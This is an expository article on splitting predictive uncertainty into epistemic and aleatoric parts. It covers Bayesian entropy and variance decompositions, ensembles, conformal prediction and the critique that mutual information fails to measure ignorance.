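# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in Bayesian and conformal prediction

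## Two kinds of uncertainty and two ways to express them

Uncertainty quantification measures how far to trust a prediction. Researchers in statistics and machine learning usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the predictor has not learned. Bayesian methods express uncertainty as probabilities, including probabilities about probabilities. Conformal prediction expresses it as sets of possible outcomes that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate.

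Two coins illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster knows that the first coin is fair. She knows only that the second has some fixed probability of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally credible to her. She should give heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2 for either coin, because the possible values for the second also average to 1/2. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use this pair to show that a single probability can hide the difference between complete ignorance of a coin's bias and certainty that the coin is fair.

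Now she tosses each coin once, and both land heads. Her forecast for the first coin stays at 1/2, because she already knew its bias. Her forecast for the second moves to 2/3. A coin with bias α lands heads with probability α, so Bayes' rule multiplies her uniform prior by α. Normalizing gives a density of 2α, whose mean is ∫₀¹ α · 2α dα = 2/3. After k heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If she sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, her forecast returns to 1/2, but the standard deviation of her belief about the bias has shrunk from 0.29 before any tosses to 0.05.

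Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain for someone who knew its true probability given the available inputs. Epistemic uncertainty, or model ignorance, comes from not knowing that true probability. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the final prediction, before it is divided into these two parts. The coin known to be fair and the coin of unknown bias have the same total uncertainty, which is the largest that a forecast between two outcomes can have. For the fair coin, all of it is aleatoric. For the other coin, it is a mixture, and the forecaster cannot tell in what proportion, because the aleatoric part depends on the unknown bias and is very small at a bias of 0.99 but large at 0.5.

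Suppose a player wins a bet by calling the next toss correctly. If she must call immediately, she wins half the time with either coin, so the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't help her. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) makes this point about single tosses, where both kinds merge into uncertainty about one event. If she gets a practice toss first, she still wins half the time with the fair coin, but with the coin of unknown bias she can call whichever face came up in practice and win two times in three. Unlimited practice would teach her the bias exactly, and by always calling the likelier face she would win three times in four, averaged over all the biases. Practice can therefore lower her chance of losing from 1/2 to 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is due to chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly argue that, for learning algorithms, the source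 of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must decide immediately, but it does matter to one that can decline to decide, wait, or gather more information.

### Where the line falls

A learning algorithm predicts an outcome y from inputs x, and p(y | x) is the true probability of each outcome given those inputs. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about y that remains even when p(y | x) is known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Model uncertainty arises because the best model in the family the designer chose may differ from p(y | x). Approximation uncertainty arises because the data are limited, so the model that training produces may differ from the best one in the family. More data reduces approximation uncertainty but not model uncertainty.

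The words "given those inputs" matter because how predictable a coin toss is depends on what x includes. For a bettor who knows only that someone is about to toss a coin, p(heads | x) is 1/2. For someone who also measures the speed and spin of the same throw, it can be close to 0 or 1. According to *On Why and What of Randomness* (2009), the mathematician and former magician Persi Diaconis could get ten heads in ten tosses by controlling speed and spin. There are limits to how well measurement can predict the toss, though. *Positivism in Newtonian Mechanics* (2024) quotes a physics study which found that the coin follows deterministic equations of motion, but that practically any uncertainty about the starting conditions can make the result uncertain, and that bounces on the floor add a period of chaotic motion.

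Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a machine-learning example. Suppose two classes of objects overlap when each object is described by one feature. In the overlap, no algorithm can do better than assign a probability to each class. Adding a second feature may separate the classes completely, which would remove the aleatoric uncertainty. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up.

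Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) build this dependence into the definition in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a widely cited paper on the reliability of engineered structures. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise, so the label depends partly on what the modeler intends to do. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies the idea to a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. The chatbot's uncertainty about the right answer is aleatoric given only the conversation so far, but epistemic if we count the follow-up question it could ask to reduce that uncertainty.

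The chatbot case seems paradoxical only if the input x is allowed to change. The definition by true probability gives one answer for a fixed x and another when x changes. The case does show that "reducible" is a risky synonym for "epistemic". The synonym also fails when the model family is too simple. If a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, some error remains however much data is collected. As the ICLR post recounts, one camp calls this error aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, and another calls it epistemic because a better family of models could. Under the definition by true probability it is epistemic, because the true probability can be known and the straight line misses it.

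These disagreements are common. The ICLR post tabulates nine schools of thought about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that two words cannot describe all the quantities researchers use them for. They would rather start from the decision at stake and its possible losses.

A more radical position holds that uncertainty about everyday events is entirely epistemic. If a coin obeys deterministic laws, its fall seems random only because the observer failed to measure what determines it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) treats the coin this way and concludes that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is unambiguous only within a given model. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a half-joking post on the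 forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that only quantum measurement might be truly random. Commenters replied that chaotic systems amplify microscopic differences to a visible scale, so quantum randomness may well affect the coin toss.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti had a better reason for distrusting objective chance, one that does not depend on physics. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, a review of Bayesian reasoning for physicists, quotes his slogan that probability does not exist and illustrates it with a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. The program might print a far-off binary digit of pi, which is fixed but unknown to the observer, or it might use physical noise. In both cases, someone who has to predict the output is uncertain, and her probability describes her degree of belief. Fowlie then gives chance a place in this view. If all she knows is the long-run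 frequency of 1s, and she regards the runs as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, then her degree of belief in a 1 on the next run must equal that frequency. A follower of de Finetti can therefore keep the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, without changing the mathematics, by reading "true probability" as the long-run frequency among cases with the same recorded inputs.

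### Probabilities about probabilities

Bayesian inference turns the forecaster's reasoning about the second coin into a general recipe. A model has parameters: one for the coin, its bias, and perhaps millions for a neural network. The modeler first assigns a credibility to every setting of the parameters, called the prior. Then comes the training data D. Each setting h makes those data more or less probable, and multiplying its prior credibility by that probability and rescaling gives its new credibility:

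p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(D | h).

The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over model parameters given the training data. For the coin, the flat prior became the density 2α.

Each setting h gives its own probability p(y | x, h) for the outcome at a new input x. The predictive distribution is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the posterior, and for the coin it was the 2/3. Averaging is right for a single bet, but it loses the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman put it, epistemic uncertainty gets "averaged out".

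The remedy is to look at the individual probabilities before averaging them. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe two levels of distribution. A first-order distribution assigns probabilities to outcomes, for example 0.7 that a photograph shows a cat, 0.2 a dog and 0.1 a fox. A second-order distribution assigns probabilities to such triples, and so expresses doubt about the probabilities themselves. For the fair coin it is a spike at 1/2, and for the unknown coin it is flat from 0 to 1. The tighter the second-order distribution, the surer the learner is of the true probabilities, whatever they are.

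In the Bayesian approach, the second-order distribution at an input x is the distribution of the model's predictions when its parameters are drawn from the posterior. The model has one posterior, but the second-order distribution varies with x, because parameter settings that give similar predictions for one photograph may give very different predictions for another. Some networks skip the posterior and output a second-order distribution directly, typically a Dirichlet, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities.

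Nobody can compute the exact posterior average for a large neural network, so practitioners approximate it, very often with an ensemble. They train several networks separately and treat each one's prediction as a draw from the second-order distribution. Suppose five networks give the probability that a scan shows a tumor. If all five give 0.5, their predictions agree. If they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the predictions differ, and practitioners interpret that disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. This measure is coarse because deep ensembles are small. Wimmer and colleagues note that the computation required for training usually limits them to between five and ten networks, so they can miss whole regions of the second-order distribution, which hurts the epistemic estimate in particular.

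### Sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction produces a set of outcomes that contains the true one at a rate fixed in advance, without using a prior or a posterior. Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, stresses that it doesn't require assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution or rely on very large samples. The most common variant, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

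1. Train any model on one part of the data and set the rest, n calibration cases, aside.
2. Give each calibration case a conformity score, a number for how far the true outcome lies from the model's prediction. Here a larger score means a worse fit.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate δ, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take as threshold the score in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
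4. For a new input, keep every candidate outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature and we score it by the absolute error in degrees. On nine calibration days, the sorted errors are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 4.0. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the error at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 2.6. If the model forecasts 18.0 degrees for a new day, the prediction set runs from 15.4 to 20.6. For 90% coverage, the threshold would be 4.0. For 95%, the position rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the prediction set must include every temperature to guarantee coverage.

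The same steps work for classification, where the score for each class is one minus the model's probability for that class. If the model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.70, the prediction set is {cat, dog}.

The guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − δ, where C(X) is the prediction set for a new input X and Y is its true outcome. To prove it, we rank the new day's error with the nine old ones, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new day from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because its large errors raise the threshold and widen the prediction sets.

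The guarantee does require exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Successive tosses of the coin with unknown bias are exchangeable, since heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 1/6, but they are not independent for the forecaster, because one head raises her probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. If somebody swaps the coin halfway through, or the calibration days all fell in spring and the new day falls in August, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

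The guarantee is also marginal, so it averages over all inputs, whereas a conditional guarantee would hold at each input separately. Suppose four days in five are calm, and the prediction sets cover the outcome on 95% of calm days but only 20% of stormy ones. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, as promised, but a sailor has little to rely on before a storm. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a patient who wants to know how reliable a test is for her, not for patients on average.

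The average is also over possible sets of calibration data. If the days are independent draws and no two scores tie, the standard deviation of coverage across these sets at the 80% setting is about 12 percentage points with nine calibration days and a little over one point with 999.

Before any practice tosses, the forecast for each coin is 1/2. Heads and tails therefore both score 0.5, as does every calibration toss, so conformal prediction gives both coins the same prediction set, {heads, tails}.

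## How predictive uncertainty is split into two numbers

Bayesian methods can distinguish the two coins because they keep the individual probabilities behind each forecast. The usual summary of those probabilities starts with entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is.

An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8 and nothing for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise:

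H[p] = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the outcomes y.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. With K possible classes, the entropy is at most log₂ K. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

### Deriving the identity

Fix one input x. Let p_h(y) be the probability that the parameter setting h gives to outcome y, and let E stand for an average over the posterior. The predictive distribution is then p̄(y) = E[p_h(y)], and its entropy is the total uncertainty. Replacing the first p̄(y) in the entropy formula by this average gives

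H[p̄] = −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y) = −E[Σ p_h(y) log p̄(y)].

The remaining logarithm can be written as log p̄(y) = log p_h(y) − log(p_h(y)/p̄(y)). Substituting this splits the total in two:

H[p̄] = E[H[p_h]] + E[Σ p_h(y) log(p_h(y)/p̄(y))].

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy, the average entropy of the individual predictions. The second is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each individual prediction lies from the combined one. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the mutual information is zero only when every parameter setting with posterior weight makes the same prediction.

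A guessing game makes these terms easier to understand. Someone draws a parameter setting h from the posterior and then draws an outcome from p_h. If a player has to forecast the outcome without seeing h, her best forecast is p̄, and her average surprise is the total entropy. If she sees h, she forecasts p_h, and her average surprise is the conditional entropy. The mutual information is how much knowing h reduces her average surprise, in bits.

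Researchers usually take the conditional entropy as the aleatoric part and the mutual information as the epistemic part. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) reason that fixing one parameter setting essentially removes the epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy that remains is a natural measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Since nobody knows which setting is right, they average this entropy over the posterior. If several probable settings lead to quite different predictions, the mutual information is high, which they consider a sign of high epistemic uncertainty.

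The fair coin has 1 bit of total uncertainty, none of which is mutual information. The coin of unknown bias also has a total of 1 bit, but averaging the entropy over all biases from 0 to 1 gives 0.721 bits, which leaves 0.279 bits of mutual information. After one toss that lands heads, the total falls to 0.918 bits and the mutual information to 0.197. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the total is 1 bit again, but only 0.007 bits of it is mutual information.

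### Five models in bits

An ensemble of M models replaces the posterior average with a plain one. If model m predicts p_m, then

- total uncertainty is H[(p₁ + … + p_M)/M], the entropy of the averaged prediction;
- aleatoric uncertainty is (H[p₁] + … + H[p_M])/M, the average of the entropies;
- epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose five models estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumor, and they give 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the average of the five entropies, (4 × 0.469 + 1)/5 = 0.575 bits, which leaves 0.425 bits for the epistemic part. The table compares this ensemble with three others.

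| Probabilities from the five models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1 | 0.740 | 0.260 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 1 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

The small number of models in an ensemble limits the epistemic figure. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, point out that an ensemble's epistemic figure is the mutual information between the predicted class and the index of a randomly chosen model. It therefore cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With two classes the limit is 1 bit, but five models can reach at most 0.971 bits, when three are certain of one class and two are certain of the other.

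Small ensembles also tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues note that the estimate is too low on average when the members are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that this shortfall shrinks as members are added. For the coin of unknown bias, five random draws give about 0.23 bits on average, while the exact value is 0.279.

### The variance version

When the outcome is a number, such as a temperature, variance can take the place of entropy. Suppose model m predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ²_m. The law of total variance then gives

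total variance = mean of the σ²_m + variance of the μ_m.

The equation holds because the average of y² under model m is σ²_m + μ²_m. Averaging this over the models and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the two terms on the right. The first is the average noise variance that the models predict, and the second is the variance of their predicted means.

If five models forecast 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 degrees, each with a variance of 4, the aleatoric part is 4, the epistemic part is 2 and the total is 6. These values are in squared degrees, which are awkward to interpret. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) suggests taking square roots. The resulting standard deviations are in degrees, but the two parts, 2 and 1.41, no longer sum to the total, 2.45.

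A network can learn to predict its own noise without anyone labeling the noise in the training data. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the network two outputs, a prediction ŷ and a log variance s, and train it to minimize

½ e^(−s) (y − ŷ)² + ½ s.

A large s shrinks the squared-error term but increases the second term. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance e^s equals the typical squared error for inputs of that kind. Their experiments used a version with absolute errors, which worked better on images. To get the second number, they used Monte Carlo dropout: they made 50 predictions for each image, switching off a random selection of the network's units each time, and measured how much the predictions varied.

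The variance and entropy versions can give different results. If two models both forecast 18 degrees, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 5, the variance of the means is zero, but the mutual information is positive because the spreads differ. The epistemic shares can also differ when the outcome is yes or no. For the ensemble with predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, 51% of the total is epistemic in the variance version and 42% in the entropy version.

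*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives the uncertainty measure from how a user would penalize errors. Variance is the expected squared error of the best single-number forecast, and entropy is the expected logarithmic loss of the best probability forecast.

Another drawback of entropy is that it can be negative for continuous outcomes. A Gaussian distribution has negative entropy when its standard deviation is below about 0.24, so changing the units can change the sign of the aleatoric term. The mutual information doesn't depend on the units.

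### From choosing experiments to reporting ignorance

The mutual information is much older than its use as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used it to compare experiments by how much an experimenter could expect to learn from them. He built on Shannon's work and represented the experimenter's existing knowledge as a prior over the parameters. He applied the measure to designing experiments whose object was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Statisticians still call it Lindley's measure, and *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) lists developing priors and optimal designs among its uses.

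When the forecaster first tosses the coin of unknown bias, the entropy of her belief about the bias falls by 0.279 bits whether it lands heads or tails, so she learns that much about the bias. This is the same mutual information found earlier by comparing the entropies of the outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, which means that on average she learns as much about the parameters from the outcome as she would learn about the outcome from the parameters.

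*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) applies this symmetry to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, because labels cost money. The goal is to choose the example whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior the most. Calculating this directly requires updating the posterior for every candidate example and every label it might receive, then measuring entropy in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. By symmetry, the same answer can be calculated from the entropies of the predicted labels, using only the current posterior. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

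BALD used the conditional entropy for a narrow purpose, to avoid wasting labels on noise. An older method chose the examples with the highest total entropy, so in classification it could repeatedly select examples from regions where the labels were noisy. It would give the same score to a scan on which all five models predict 0.5 and one on which they predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. BALD scores the first scan 0 and the second 0.425, so it selects the second for labeling.

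Wimmer and colleagues observe that Houlsby and colleagues used the score to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, whereas later researchers used it to measure uncertainty about the outcome. I think this change of purpose matters, because a score for choosing which example to label next only has to rank the candidates well, while a measure of how ignorant a model is about one prediction has to be meaningful by itself.

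Deep learning researchers adopted the new reading between 2016 and 2018. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Yarin Gal wrote in his 2016 doctoral thesis that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and he and his colleagues explicitly linked this sum to the entropy identity in 2017.

Kendall and Gal brought the two kinds of uncertainty to computer vision to improve predictions and to flag images unlike the training data. They used the variance version for depth estimates from photographs. When classifying pixels, they measured aleatoric uncertainty by entropy and epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the network's raw scores rather than by mutual information.

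Kendall and Gal (2017) tested whether the two parts behave as their names suggest by training a depth model on a quarter, a half and all of one collection of photographs. As the training data grew, the epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the model trained on the full collection on a different set of photographs, of indoor scenes, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance hardly changed. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. In their classification results, however, moving from street scenes to indoor scenes raised the aleatoric entropy from 0.111 to 0.264, as well as raising the epistemic measure almost ninefold.

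Depeweg and colleagues gave both the entropy and variance versions for networks with an extra random input, which can represent complicated noise. They used the entropy version to choose training data, as Houlsby and colleagues had. On three small simulated problems, they compared choosing points by mutual information with choosing them by total entropy, five times each. After 150 rounds, mutual information gave clearly better predictions in two problems and about the same in the third, where the two measures behaved alike.

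One of the problems also showed that the epistemic estimate depends on more than the amount of nearby data. In a simulation called wet-chicken, an agent that moves past one edge is sent back to the opposite side. The estimate was highest near that edge, even though data were scarcer elsewhere, because the abrupt return made the motion harder to learn. Depeweg and colleagues also used the split in reinforcement learning, so that a designer could weigh the risk from a poor model separately from the risk due to chance.

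### A theorem and an interpretation

The entropy identity is a theorem about averages that holds for any collection of probability distributions with any weights. The ensemble formulas use only the predictions, as Christensen and colleagues note, so the split is valid however those predictions were produced. Five randomly chosen distributions would split as exactly as the outputs of five trained networks. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute its interpretation.

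To read the two terms as noise and ignorance, we need three premises that the theorem does not supply.

1. **The posterior is exact.** The averages have to run over every parameter setting in proportion to its true posterior probability. If an approximation leaves out settings that fit the data well but predict something else, some of the disagreement goes missing.
2. **The model class contains the truth.** Some parameter setting has to reproduce p(y | x). Otherwise the models may agree on a wrong prediction, and the entropy of that prediction will pass for noise.
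3. **The measure behaves as ignorance should.** It ought to be highest when the learner knows least. For the coin of unknown bias, about which the forecaster knows nothing, the mutual information is 0.279 bits on a scale that runs to 1.

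## Whether mutual information measures ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues find 0.279 bits far too low for a forecaster who knows nothing about a coin's bias, and they argue that mutual information does not measure ignorance. Their objection rests on three of the properties they think a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have.

1. It should be highest when the belief is uniform, so that all possible outcome probabilities are equally credible.
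2. It should rise, or at least not fall, when the belief spreads out around the same average.
3. It should stay the same when the belief moves elsewhere without changing shape.

They also require that the measure never be negative and that it be zero for a learner who is certain of the true probabilities. Mutual information meets both requirements.

### The uniform belief and the trick coins

Suppose instead that the forecaster knows the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed and considers the two equally likely. Her forecast is still 1/2, so the total is still 1 bit. But each possible coin has an entropy of 0, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. By this measure, her epistemic uncertainty is more than three times that of the forecaster who considers every bias possible, even though she has ruled out all biases between 0 and 1.

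This is because mutual information averages how far each possible prediction lies from the combined one. Under the uniform belief, many of the possible biases are close to 1/2 and add little, while both trick coins are as far from 1/2 as possible. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the numbers are correct, since a single toss reveals which trick coin it is. But they conclude that mutual information measures "divergence or conflict" rather than ignorance.

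Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, consider the same two beliefs and reach the opposite conclusion. They imagine a machine that always lights the same one of two signals, and a user who has not yet pressed the button to see which. In their view, this user should have the highest epistemic uncertainty, because only the differences between the possible models matter for a prediction, regardless of how many models there are.

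It is also doubtful that a uniform belief represents complete ignorance. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the original critique, acknowledges that statisticians and decision theorists dispute the first property. An old objection is that a belief can't be uniform over everything at once. If the forecaster's belief is uniform over the bias, she gives a probability of 1/4 to a bias below 1/4, but if it is uniform over the square of the bias, she gives it 1/16. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer either belief.

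Wimmer and colleagues themselves raise a related worry. The same uniform distribution over the coin's bias represents both a forecaster who knows nothing and one who knows that the coin came from a bag in which all biases are equally common. For the second forecaster, 0.279 bits is a sensible value. They suggest that the problem may be using probabilities to represent ignorance, and that richer representations, such as credal sets, might do better.

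A worse problem is that the first property conflicts with the second. We can start from the uniform belief, imagine tossing the coin once, and replace its bias with the result, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A bias of 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, which still averages 0.7. The replacement therefore spreads the belief without changing its average, and the result is the belief about the trick coins. Any measure that rises with spread must be higher for the trick coins than for the uniform belief, and any measure that never falls with spread must be at least as high. So the ranking that looked like a defect of mutual information follows from the second property.

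### Spreading and shifting a belief

Wimmer and colleagues claim that mutual information also violates the second property, but their example does not show this. It starts with a belief split evenly between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 and ends with the uniform belief. The average bias falls from 0.70 to 0.50, so the change is not a spread around the same average. Mutual information also rises from 0.242 to 0.279 bits, as the property requires.

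Sale and colleagues prove that mutual information always rises under such a spread. This follows because the divergence of a prediction from a fixed average is a convex function of that prediction, and adding noise to the input of a convex function raises its average value.

Total entropy fails the strict form of the property because it depends only on the average prediction. It is 1 bit for the fair coin, the coin of unknown bias and the trick coins. Whether that is a fault depends on what total uncertainty is used for. A forecaster who must bet once, immediately, has only an even chance of winning in all three cases.

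The complaint is correct that shifting a belief without changing its spread can change its mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues compare a belief that is uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 with one that is uniform from 0.45 to 0.85. They report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second figure seems to be a mistake, because direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043. The effect is larger near 0 and 1. A belief split between biases of 0.4 and 0.6 has 0.029 bits of mutual information, and one split between 0.8 and 1.0 has 0.108.

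*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) defends the third property on the ground that epistemic uncertainty should reflect only how much an agent knows, not the aleatoric uncertainty that this knowledge implies. But mutual information is the expected reduction in logarithmic loss from learning the true probability, an interpretation that Sale and colleagues also give. Learning the true probability reduces this loss more, on average, when the forecast is 0.9 and a coin's true probability of heads is 0.8 or 1.0 than when the forecast is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.4 or 0.6. The third property is therefore incompatible with using logarithmic loss to measure ignorance.

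The dispute is largely about what "ignorance" means. Mutual information is a poor measure of how few possibilities the learner has ruled out, but under logarithmic loss it is the right measure of how much worse the forecast is because the learner doesn't know the true probability, provided that the learner's belief is sound.

### Should the two parts add up?

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that good measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would sum to the total. Before a learner has seen any data, its epistemic uncertainty and its total uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both measures have the same maximum, subtracting one from the other gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even though the outcome may be random. They conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, which it should approach as data arrive.

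The argument is valid but again relies on the first property. Mutual information starts at 0.279 bits for the coin, so the contradiction does not arise. Sale and colleagues justify the sum by defining the parts as expected losses, much as in the guessing game. The aleatoric part is the loss that remains once the forecaster learns the true probability, and the epistemic part is the rest, so the two add up to the total by definition. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, go further and hold that uncertainty measures need no axioms, because the choice of loss determines the measures.

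Another part of the critique still holds despite this defense. Defining the aleatoric estimate as an expected loss makes it a coherent summary of the forecaster's belief, but it doesn't measure the noise. Before any tosses, her estimate is 0.721 bits whichever coin it is. The true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it is two-headed, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It also changes as she learns, even though the coin stays the same.

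### What the experiments found

Wimmer and colleagues looked for these problems in image classifiers. They used ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations. For each Laplace approximation, they trained one network, fit a Gaussian distribution around its parameters and drew ten samples from it. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST and small color photographs in ten classes from CIFAR-10. They scaled all the measures to run from 0 to 1.

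In one experiment, they increased the training data from 1% of the available images to all of them. They expected the epistemic part to start high and fall, and the aleatoric part to rise toward a constant. The table gives averages over the test images.

| Images and method | Aleatoric, 1% of data | Aleatoric, all data | Epistemic, 1% of data | Epistemic, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ensemble | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
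| MNIST, Laplace | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.766 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.710 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 0.636 | 0.046 | 0.214 | 0.028 |

In three of the four cases, the aleatoric estimate also started high and fell. The photographs did not become less ambiguous as the training set grew, so most of the CIFAR-10 ensemble's aleatoric estimate of 0.710 must have been ignorance misclassified as noise. This can also happen with exact Bayesian inference. For a two-headed coin, the aleatoric estimate starts at 0.721 bits and shrinks toward 0 as the coin keeps landing heads.

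The epistemic part was erratic as well. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, it rose to 0.332 when the training data doubled to 2%, then fell with more data. With 1% of the MNIST images, the Laplace approximation's estimate was more than forty times the ensemble's. Both methods used the same formula, so the difference must come from how they represent the posterior.

In another experiment, Wimmer and colleagues added noise by shrinking the images. At a tenth of the original resolution, or about 3 × 3 pixels, the MNIST ensemble's aleatoric part had risen from 0.005 to 0.529, as expected, but its epistemic part had risen only from 0.003 to 0.012. The researchers had expected a clearer rise in the epistemic part because the boundaries between the classes become more complicated. That expectation is less convincing than the one about sample size, because a network trained on tens of thousands of blurred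 digits may have little left to learn about them, even if it still often misclassifies them.

They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on near-squares and random polygons. They expected the near-squares to raise mainly the aleatoric part. This was roughly true with the ensemble, but with the Laplace approximation most of the increase was epistemic. Either result is defensible, because a near-square is ambiguous and also unlike anything in the training data. The polygons should have raised the epistemic part, because they belong to neither class. With the Laplace approximation almost all of the increase was epistemic, but with the ensemble both parts rose.

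These experiments show that the usual practice does not reliably separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They are weaker evidence against mutual information itself, because they test the measure and the approximation together, and nobody knew the true values of either kind of uncertainty.

### Two replacements

Sale and colleagues replace entropy with variance and calculate it separately for each class, or label. Let θ_k be the probability that a model gives to class k, and θ̄_k its average over the models. Then

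θ̄_k(1 − θ̄_k) = E[θ_k(1 − θ_k)] + Var(θ_k).

The left side is the total uncertainty about whether the outcome is class k, and the terms on the right are its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Summing over all the classes gives a single figure for the input.

Suppose two models classify a scan, and both give melanoma a probability of 0.1. One gives lung cancer 0.8 and lymphoma 0.1, and the other gives lung cancer 0.1 and lymphoma 0.8. The epistemic part is 0 for melanoma and 0.1225 for each of the other two classes, so a doctor can see which classes the models disagree about. In a real example, Sale and colleagues found a scan with negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest asking an expert to label more cases of only those two classes.

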